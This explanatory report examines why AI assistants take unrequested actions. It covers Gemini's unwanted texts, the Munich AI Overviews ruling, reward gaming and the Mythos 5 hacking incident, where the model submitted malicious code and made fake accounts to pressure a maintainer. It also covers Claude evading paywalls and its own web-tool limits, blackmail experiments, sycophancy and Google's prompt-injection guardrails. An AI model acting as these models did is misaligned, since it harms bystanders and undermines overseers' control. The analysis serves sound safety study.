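Google resisted extending this view that far in a dispute with US senator Marsha Blackburn in late 2025. Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. In a letter described in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Google called hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, an industry-wide problem and wrote that trouble arises when consumers use models meant for developers. Blackburn (2025) replied that this was "not simply a technical glitch" but a failure of oversight. She understood Google to be calling such falsehoods unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than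 calling them common.

Gemini's loops and Gemma's accusations both came from learned probabilities, and neither needed a faulty line of code. A company can make a model loop less by training it further or by adding a rule that cuts off a response when it starts to repeat itself, but nobody has found a way to stop models from stating falsehoods altogether. A company that calls something a bug often means that it expects to be able to fix it, so Hassabis may have had good reason not to use the word in front of a president.

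Learned faults are also harder to reproduce than written ones, and so harder to fix. Gemini's responses involve chance, so the same conversation might end in an unwanted text once and never again. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens in one of every 100,000 comparable conversations. Google would need about 300,000 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a repair, it would need about 300,000 more, all without a failure, to be similarly confident that the rate had fallen below one in 100,000. Retraining can also disrupt behaviour that used to be fine, as Yang and colleagues found with updates to other companies' models.

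The software around the model doesn't have these problems. People wrote the confirmation screen, the permission settings and the code that passes a command to Windows, and they can test them in the usual way. Google may be unable to guarantee that Gemini will never propose sending a fictional declaration to a real person, but it can write a rule that no text leaves the phone until the user has tapped a button beneath the full message and the recipient's name. If a text is sent anyway, that is an ordinary software bug. The case against the product is therefore much stronger for missing or weak checks than for the model's bad proposals, although how well such checks work for agents in general is a separate question.

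Users have some responsibility too. Commenters on Reddit criticised Tassos for running Turbo mode, and he accepted part of the blame, arguing that it was shared between "the user for trusting it and the creator" for building a system without protection against obviously dangerous commands. That seems about right. By switching on Turbo mode he agreed not to be asked about each command, but he had not agreed to lose a drive, and Google had advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals. Asking about every command offers only limited protection, though, because people who see too many confirmation screens stop reading them.

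It is also unclear how common these failures are. Incidents reach the press because they are dramatic, and no one outside Google can count the conversations and commands that went well. Other Antigravity users reported similar incidents on Reddit, and *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes the loss of an entire C: drive on 21 July 2026, though the only evidence for that loss is the user's own account. The cases show that Google's products have had serious defects, but they can't establish that defects cause most unrequested actions.

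### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has held Google responsible for what its AI wrote without having to decide whether anything in the software was broken. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted two related publishing companies most of the injunction they had sought over AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI had confused the publishers with other businesses. None of the pages it linked to connected them with those businesses, and the first source it listed didn't mention the publishers.

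The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used and directed them to an online form. On 24 February it asked for more information. In court it argued that it was only displaying what third parties had published, and so had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. It added that changes made through machine learning had since made the text disappear.

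The judges rejected the comparison with a list of search results and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims found in none of its sources. They reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, that only Google could influence the algorithms it runs on, and that Google could check the output, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on. Each violation of the order can cost the company up to €250,000.

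German law allowed the court to order this without finding Google at fault, because a person whose rights are being infringed can demand that whoever is causing the infringement stop. The judges did not have to identify what had gone wrong inside the model or decide whether an engineer could have prevented it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. A claim for damages would normally be harder because it requires intent or negligence.

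The question is not settled even in Germany. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. A Berlin court dealt with a similar question days after the Munich ruling, and *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, by the law firm Grünecker (2026), presents the two decisions as part of an emerging debate. Google maintains that overviews can occasionally misread web pages, as traditional search results can, and that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder (2026).

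The case concerned statements, and no court has yet applied its reasoning to a text message sent by Gemini. Parts of that reasoning would easily apply, since Google controls the messaging feature at least as fully as it controls AI Overviews, and the advice to verify does not help someone whose acquaintance has already received the message. But the publishers had done nothing to cause the false summary, whereas Google says that A may have pressed "Yes". A court hearing A's case would have to establish what was on the screen and how A responded. Google's public reply did not show this, though its records might.

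## The view that training produces behaviour nobody asked for

A confirmation screen can stop Gemini from sending an unwanted text, but leaves open why Gemini proposed it. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, often look for the cause in training. In their view, a model can interpret a request correctly and still do something else, because training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted.

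If this view is right, the problem is harder to remedy than a vague request, which users can reword, or a faulty screen, which Google can fix. A tendency that comes from training may appear in every product built on the model, even when the instructions are clear.

### How a reward can teach the wrong thing

Much of post-training works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a program, another model or a person scores the attempt. Researchers call this score the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward measures only part of what the developers want, and training does nothing to preserve the qualities it leaves out.

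Specification gaming is behaviour that earns the reward without achieving its purpose. In a well-known DeepMind example from 2017, Popov and colleagues were training a simulated robot arm to put a red toy brick on top of a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the bricks. DeepMind described the example again in 2020 in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*.

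Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is flawless. The model learns a different goal that coincided with the right one throughout training, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. In 2022 Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside an expert program that always visited them in the correct order, so following the expert earned the full reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalties. It could still navigate, but it had learned to follow a partner instead of learning the order.

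Something similar could happen to an assistant on a phone. Suppose whenever the assistant drafted a message in training, the user wanted it sent. The assistant might learn to send every draft, and later send one written as part of a made-up story. That would fit the text A's acquaintance received in January, but it is only a guess, because no public evidence connects that text with Gemini's training.

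A reward for finishing tasks can favour breaking rules. Suppose an agent can finish a task only by breaking a rule. It scores 0 if it stops, 1 if it finishes undetected, and −c if the scoring system detects the violation. If the system detects a proportion p of violations, breaking the rule scores (1 − p) − pc on average, which is better than stopping when p is below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty as large as the reward (c = 1), training favours the violation unless the system catches at least half of them. With a penalty nine times the reward (c = 9), it needs to catch only a tenth. Real training is messier, and a long task gives the scoring system more chances to miss something.

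Flawed rewards may also affect behaviour well beyond the tasks that contain them. In November 2025 Anthropic published a paper on an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers had first given it documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, so the experiment is evidence that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

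Unrequested behaviour may come from the text a model is trained on as well as from rewards. In earlier experiments with invented scenarios, Claude models resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, the models picked up the pattern while learning to predict text, before anyone rewarded them for completing tasks.

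### Whether Lee was asking about a mistake or misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, a year before the meeting in Seoul, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user gets the system to do harm that its developer doesn't want. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm against the developer's intentions, while in a mistake it does harm unknowingly. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

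Lee was asking about actions that users had not requested. These could be mistakes or misalignment, depending on what information the system was acting on, but they are not misuse. An assistant that texts the wrong Minji because it confused two contacts has made a mistake. If it notes in its reasoning that the user wants to see a draft first, but sends the message anyway to complete the task, it is misaligned. The text might be the same in both cases, so neither Minji nor the user could tell from it what had gone wrong.

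Hassabis's remark about imprecise instructions describes a mistake, while his laboratory's paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should try to train a well-behaved model, and they should also monitor it and restrict its access in case the training fails. The guardrails Hassabis recommended to Lee resemble the second defence. The paper is about harms grave enough to threaten humanity, unlike a stray text message, but the distinction between a mistake and misalignment also applies to small harms.

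It is hard to tell whether a language model has done something "knowingly", because nobody can directly observe what it knows. Researchers can, however, ask a model whether an action is acceptable and then see whether it takes that action during a task.

### A warning that changed the answers but not the actions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, made this comparison after one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

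In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

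Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software around it periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

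After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its actions did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate above about 88%, with 95% confidence. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

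An explicit prohibition therefore made a very large difference, much as stated constraints did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. But missing instructions can't fully explain the attacks. The rule against attacking follows from knowing that the target is a bystander, and Mythos 5 stated that rule when asked. It could therefore have inferred the missing instruction, but it didn't apply the rule while working. No other evidence on unrequested actions comes as close to meeting DeepMind's definition of misalignment.

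Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would do harm. This result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all versions of Claude.

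The researchers describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. It often argued that the maintainer had to be fake because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use them. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial.

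All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is limited evidence because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for the truth had less need of bad arguments. Their comparison between models is better evidence. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model.

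They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for holding back that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
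| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

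GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons may go ahead when the attack is easier. The low figures for the newest Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that someone was testing their alignment. They may have become better behaved or only better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be misleading in the opposite direction, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated, and it might act differently where the consequences are real.

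### What Claude did on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers more ordinary work than hacking exercises, closer to the everyday requests Lee had in mind. It describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported earlier that year.

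*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports the best-known case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had been told to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. This is poor evidence of misalignment, because such an instruction comes close to requesting this kind of behaviour, and Hassabis's explanation fits the case well. Still, a sensible person given the same instruction would not have sent the police a false tip.

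The cases involving restricted data are stronger evidence. A fee shows that the owner wants to limit access, so the user shouldn't have to tell the agent not to avoid it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying. This looks like a small version of the problem in the British test, in which the model treated a limit as an obstacle to finishing the job. However, no one has published a comparison that would show whether Claude could have identified these actions as wrong when asked.

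These cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The company found most of them by searching its own transcripts, in a review that began with hacking tests in July and later widened. A developer that searches this hard and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't, so Claude's prominence in the evidence doesn't prove that other companies' models behave better.

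### The objection that the tests mislead the models

Sceptics reply that many of these results come from contrived or ambiguous tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* makes this case about four earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The article concludes that the model was misled by accident and believed what it was told.

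The objection is largely right for at least one of the four incidents. SecurityWeek reported that the model's reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise 87% of the time and raised the possibility of harming an outsider only 1% of the time. The model also tried repeatedly to abandon the task after finding its target unreachable. In DeepMind's terms, this was mostly a careless mistake.

Such incidents also seem to be rare. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But this doesn't establish the risk per run, because many runs may have offered no opportunity to do such damage.

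The objection also weakens the blackmail experiments and the later case studies in which Anthropic reported models altering records or protecting other models against a user's wishes. Researchers wrote those scenarios to see whether a model would misbehave. The results show that models can, but are a poor guide to how often they will. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of research and found no confirmed cases.

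The replay of the July attack withstands the objection better than the other results, because Järviniemi and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity. Before adding their 16 statements, they replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" for real people, with neutral ones. Some doubt remains, since the replay was itself a simulation, and the statements appeared in a summary that still contained some contradictory material, not in an order from the user. But neither point easily explains why Mythos 5, working from the same summary, could give the right answer when questioned and then do the wrong thing when left to continue. The researchers acknowledge that the finding may not apply outside hacking exercises. Breaking into things is the assignment in those exercises, but not for an assistant that manages someone's calendar.

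Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This admission deserves some weight because the company could have blamed everything on a configuration error and an outside tester.

### The evidence on Gemini

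None of the models in the British study was a Gemini model, and it would be unfair to judge Gemini by Claude's record. Google DeepMind's published tests have mostly measured what models are able to do rather than how they behave unprompted. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at the laboratory described 16 tests of two abilities a model would need to pursue a hidden aim, evading oversight and reasoning about its own situation. They found no worrying level of either ability in the models they tested, which included versions of Gemini. Google used the tests again in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The model was better than its predecessor at reasoning about its situation but remained below Google's alert level.

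Those results are mildly reassuring about secret plotting, but the tests measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They would also be a poor way to detect the problem in Mythos 5, which probably had no hidden aim. The British researchers think it was trying to complete the task it had been given.

The most relevant evidence about Gemini's tendencies comes from an accident in May 2026, a few weeks after Lee asked his question. During a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing company, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies. Its task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and internet access was on by mistake, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available login details in the other two.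 It stopped as soon as it recognised that the companies were real.

Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames human error, and the details mostly support this. Two companies shared a name, which is the same problem as having two contacts called Minji, and the open connection was a fault in the test's setup. i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, nonetheless said the incidents highlighted the importance of training powerful models to behave responsibly.

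By DeepMind's definitions, Gemini made a mistake in May. It broke into systems before establishing whose they were, but stopped when it found out. In the replay, Mythos 5 kept going after 16 statements that its target was real. Three break-ins from one faulty exercise are too few to show that Gemini would reliably stop, especially if stopping meant failing a task it had already worked on for hours.

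## Does more exact wording solve the problem?

The Asia Business Daily quoted Hassabis telling Lee in April that models go astray because "our instructions are not precise". If so, people who word their requests carefully should get dependable results. Six months later Lee and his opponents put this idea to a crude public test by asking Gemini about the same political dispute, and each side got answers that suited it.

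### What Lee and his opponents asked

The dispute was about whether the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, should sit in on Cabinet meetings. Critics feared for the independence of agencies that might have to investigate the president or his allies. On 21 October 2026 Lee posted an answer from Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer dismissed the critics' position as sophistry and an unconstitutional stretch, according to the Segye Ilbo article *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026).

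Opposition politicians quickly consulted Gemini too. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the People Power Party, asked it whether the chiefs' attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and got a warning that it could. The Seoul Shinmun reported that Gemini's voice was heard at a meeting of the party's leaders, answering that AI cannot take over acts of governing. Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the same party, shared a similar warning and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", Yi reported. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, instead asked what should happen to Lee's suspended criminal trials and said Gemini had told him that they should of course resume, according to 김 of the news site iNews24.

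According to 김's Segye Ilbo article, Lee Jun-seok proposed replacing the president with Gemini, which has no criminal record and doesn't swear. He also brought up the president's earlier complaint about Gemini's odd answers.

The presidential office replied that Lee had checked the text of the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. His spokesman Sung Ki-hong said the relevant provisions were plain facts that even an AI could confirm. Sung added that Lee had made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, so it did not come from Gemini, according to *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”* (박, 2026).

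This defence is fair for part of the post. 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) lists the articles Lee cited. Article 66 of the Constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president, and Article 11 of the Government Organization Act gives the president supervision of the administration. Article 12 of the same act allows the heads of important agencies to sit in on Cabinet meetings if the prime minister designates them. Anyone can look these up. But calling the opposing view sophistry was a judgement, and Lee published it alongside the facts as if Gemini had confirmed both.

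The table sets out the questions about the Cabinet as the press reported them. Two come from newspapers that ran their own tests.

| Who asked | Question | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the chiefs may attend | Yes, and the objection is sophistry |
| Kim Jae-won | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in neutrality | It could make the agencies look less independent |
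| Chosun Ilbo | Whether having them attend is right | It is unusual, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| HuffPost Korea, first try | How to view attendance in the light of the Constitution and the act | Arguments for and against |
| HuffPost Korea, second try | The same | Against |

Some of these answers conflict less than the politicians suggested. A practice can be lawful and still damage public confidence, so "yes" could be a correct answer to both Lee and Kim. Even the Chosun Ilbo's answer, which reached Chinese readers through 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), may be compatible with the law Lee cited. If the chiefs have no automatic right to attend but the prime minister can let them, they may sometimes attend even though "in principle" they don't.

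The remaining differences have three possible causes: a question can lead the model towards an answer, the app may have information about the person asking, and the software picks words partly by chance. More exact wording helps with only some of these causes.

### Leading questions

A language model continues the text it receives, and the premises of a question are part of that text. If someone asks why a critic's claim is wrong, the most probable continuation is a list of reasons. Similarly, a question about possible harm to neutrality is likely to produce a list of harms. This can happen even if the model has no view on Cabinet meetings.

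Training on people's preferences adds a second pressure, because people often prefer to hear that they are right. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Lim (2026) writes in *Stop saying these things about AI*, a column for The Korea Herald, that models "tend to agree unless explicitly pushed to object". In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

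Studies of earlier models found both effects. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models' answers to political questions changed when researchers paraphrased the prompt, and also when the models could answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models gave way in about 58% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so most often, in about 62%. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. Newer models may be steadier, and neither study covers the Gemini that Koreans were using in October 2026.

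Na's accusation is therefore plausible but unproven. Press reports quote the answer Lee received but only paraphrase his question. The answer reads like a rebuttal of a claim rather than an explanation of the law, which suggests that the claim was in the prompt. Kim's question was at least as leading as the one the press attributes to Lee, because it named the harm he was worried about and asked whether it could occur.

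More exact wording doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose Lee had asked, "Given that Article 11 lets the president supervise every agency head, is it contradictory to bar two of them from the Cabinet?" That question precisely names the law, the people and the alleged contradiction, but it also nearly determines the answer. A vaguer question, such as "What are the arguments about this?", would probably have produced a more balanced reply. Hassabis's advice is about telling a model clearly what you want, and Lee may already have done that.

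It would help to ask a neutral question whose answer can be checked. A user could ask Gemini to quote the provision that governs who sits in on Cabinet meetings and to say whether it names these two agencies, then compare the reply with the statute. No wording would make it possible to check whether the chiefs ought to attend, because Koreans disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with Gemini.

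### A user's history and settings

Two people who type the same sentence may send the model different prompts. Depending on the settings, the app can add the user's saved instructions or details from past chats. A subscriber may also be using a different model from someone with a free account.

Suppose one user has spent a month asking for help with speeches in favour of the president's reforms, and another has spent it drafting attacks on them. If the app passes on some of this history, the model gets the same question about the Cabinet with different background for each user. The first may get an answer suited to a speechwriter and the second one suited to a critic, and neither will see why. Passing on history is often useful, because a lawyer who wants citations in every answer doesn't have to ask for them each morning. But it is a problem for anyone who plans to present the answer to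 the public as an independent opinion.

观察者网 relays critics' observation that AI tends to tailor its answers to a user's preferences and that Lee quoted Gemini without taking this into account. Whether this affected his answer or his opponents' answers is unknown, since nobody has published their settings or the rest of their conversations. As Sung points out, Lee had already argued this case in public, which shows that he didn't get his opinion from Gemini. But if he had also rehearsed the argument in the app, Gemini could have been repeating his own opinion back to him.

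Rewording the question does not remove background that the user cannot see. The user can avoid that background by asking from a new account, or with memory and saved instructions switched off.

### Chance

HuffPost Korea's reporter, 김, asked Gemini the same question twice, restarting it in between. The question was how to view the two chiefs' presence at Cabinet meetings on the basis of the Constitution and the Government Organization Act. The first answer gave both sides. It cited the act and the principle of accountable administration in favour of their attendance, and the risk to the neutrality and independence of investigations and prosecutions as an argument against it. The second answer warned of a dangerous blurring of boundaries and of a back door for controlling investigations. It concluded that the attendance of the investigation agency's chief was close to a "poison clause", presented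 as efficiency and communication.

The wording didn't change, so it can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is chance. The software picks each fragment of text at random, with a probability usually proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the model's score for the fragment and T is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible fragments and one scores a point higher, the software picks that one about 73% of the time when T is 1 and about 88% of the time when T is 0.5. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

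The words a model samples early can decide the rest of its answer, so a small difference in their probabilities can lead to a large difference in substance. An answer that begins "There are two views" is likely to continue as a balanced summary, while a list of dangers is much more likely after "This proposal carries serious dangers".

김 reports only two answers, which are enough to show that Gemini's answers varied but not how often it took each position. The article also doesn't describe the account or its settings. If Gemini could draw on past chats, the first conversation might have influenced the second, although it is hard to see why a balanced answer would lead to a one-sided one. The variation is not surprising. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August,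 also noted that chatbots can answer identical questions differently.

Because replies vary by chance, someone can also repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Suppose a neutral question produces a reply that favours the asker's side a quarter of the time. Someone who asks five times has about a 76% chance of getting at least one such reply (1 − 0.75⁵), and can post that one. There is no evidence that Lee or anyone else in the dispute did this, but a screenshot of a single answer doesn't show how many times the question was asked.

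A newspaper could separate the effects of wording, account history and chance with modest effort. It could put a neutral and a leading version of the question to both a new account and one with a long political history, repeating each combination 50 times. Those 200 conversations would give it roughly a four in five chance of detecting a wording effect that raised the share of favourable answers from 40% to 60%, and the same chance of detecting an equally large account effect. The variation within each group of 50 would show how much the answers differ by chance. Nobody in the Korean dispute reported running a test like this.

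Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the variation, but it wouldn't make the answers better. If the highest-scoring reply is one-sided, every user would get the same one-sided reply, and the consistency might make it look more authoritative.

### From answers to actions

Lee's question in April was about Gemini's actions rather than its answers. The case for exact wording is stronger for actions, because a user usually knows whether a message should be sent, while whether police chiefs belong in a Cabinet meeting is a matter of opinion.

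More exact wording can state a limit that the user had left out, and it can settle which of two instructions takes priority. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind traced some apparent disobedience in tests to conflicting instructions. Some of what looks like defiance may therefore be a model choosing between instructions it can't follow together, and whoever wrote the instructions can fix that.

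More exact wording takes more effort. Someone who wants to leave nothing open in "tell Minji I'm late" could write, "Write a polite message to Minji Park on KakaoTalk saying only that I'll be ten minutes late, and show it to me before you send it." That settles all six choices in the original request, but it is several times longer than the message to Minji, so the user might as well have typed that.

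Exact wording helps most when the user can foresee the problem. Stating the rules prevented nearly all violations in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, and telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented most attacks in the replay of the British hacking test. But in both studies the researchers knew which rule to state, because they had chosen it themselves or had already seen the model break it. A user writing a first request doesn't have that knowledge. Exact wording also can't help in a case like the January text, because nobody had requested it and there was no request to reword.

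Even a small remaining failure rate adds up. If an agent broke stated rules in 1.3% of tasks, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a user who gave it one task a week would have about a 49% chance of at least one violation in a year (1 − 0.987⁵² ≈ 49%). The rate in everyday use could be much lower, since the experiment's tasks made violations easy. But a user may be unable to recover files that an agent deletes, while someone who dislikes an answer can ask again, as 김 did.

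Hassabis's explanation is therefore useful for reducing unrequested actions, but not for ruling them out. Users who state their limits will probably prevent most of the violations they can think of in advance. Preventing the rest requires a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's wording.

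## Do built-in guardrails work?

Hassabis told Lee that anyone who builds or uses AI must include guardrails, but he didn't describe any. Google has published fairly detailed accounts of the guardrails in two of its agents, Gemini in Chrome and Gemini Spark. Gemini in Chrome can click and type on websites for its user. Spark works on tasks around the clock, including scheduled ones that run while nobody is watching. Google began rolling out Spark in May 2026, a month after the meeting in Seoul, and its *Gemini Drop* page for Korean users advertises Spark as available globally.

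Both agents have several layers of safeguards, because Google expects each layer to fail sometimes. The layers also have to deal with prompt injection, a source of unrequested actions that better wording can't remove. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls this the main new threat to agents that use a browser. If an injection made Gemini send a user's private emails to a stranger, it would look to the user as though Gemini had acted unprompted.

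### What each layer does

Google can start preventing unrequested actions during training. It taught Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a computer, to recognise high-stakes actions, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. It also trains Gemini on known prompt injections so that it learns to ignore them. Training helps in every product built on the model and doesn't interrupt anyone. But it only makes unwanted actions less likely, so other layers have to handle the ones the model still proposes.

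Permissions limit the damage a bad proposal can do, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. For each task in Chrome, a separate gate selects the relevant websites. Google's design separates sites that Gemini may only read from sites where it may also click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group. The gate doesn't receive web page content, so text hidden in a page can't influence it directly.

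Spark's permissions depend more on the user, who chooses which apps to connect. In the version for companies, each task runs in its own temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps nothing for the next session, according to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026). The consumer version is less strict. Its remote browser saves sign-in data for later sessions as a convenience, according to Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. When Spark works through the user's own copy of Chrome, it can access every site the user is signed in to, though Google says it visits only sites relevant to the task.

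Google also screens what the model reads. While Gemini works in Chrome, a classifier checks every page for hidden instructions. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, the Gemini app may show a warning when it detects suspicious content, and may leave some or all of that content out of its response.

Before an action goes ahead in Chrome, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of it and checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the Critic vetoes the action and sends feedback, and Gemini makes a new plan. After repeated vetoes, Gemini can hand the task back to the user. Like the gate, the Critic doesn't receive raw web content. Parker concedes that this gives it less context, but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject.

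A check like this suits Lee's complaint. In the January case, A was making up a story and hadn't asked Gemini to contact anyone, so a checker that compared the text message with the request would probably have blocked it. But Parker describes the Critic only for Chrome, and A was using the phone app. The check is also weaker when a request is vague. If a user types "tell Minji I'm late", a message to Minji serves the stated goal, so the Critic would probably approve it even if Gemini had picked the wrong Minji.

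Some actions also need the user's approval. Chrome has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks before Gemini opens one. It also asks before Gemini signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. For purchases, messages and other consequential steps, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Deciding whether a step is consequential may take a model's judgement, which, unlike a fixed list, can give different results each time. According to Spark's help page, the actions Gemini "is designed to" ask about include sending communications, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms.

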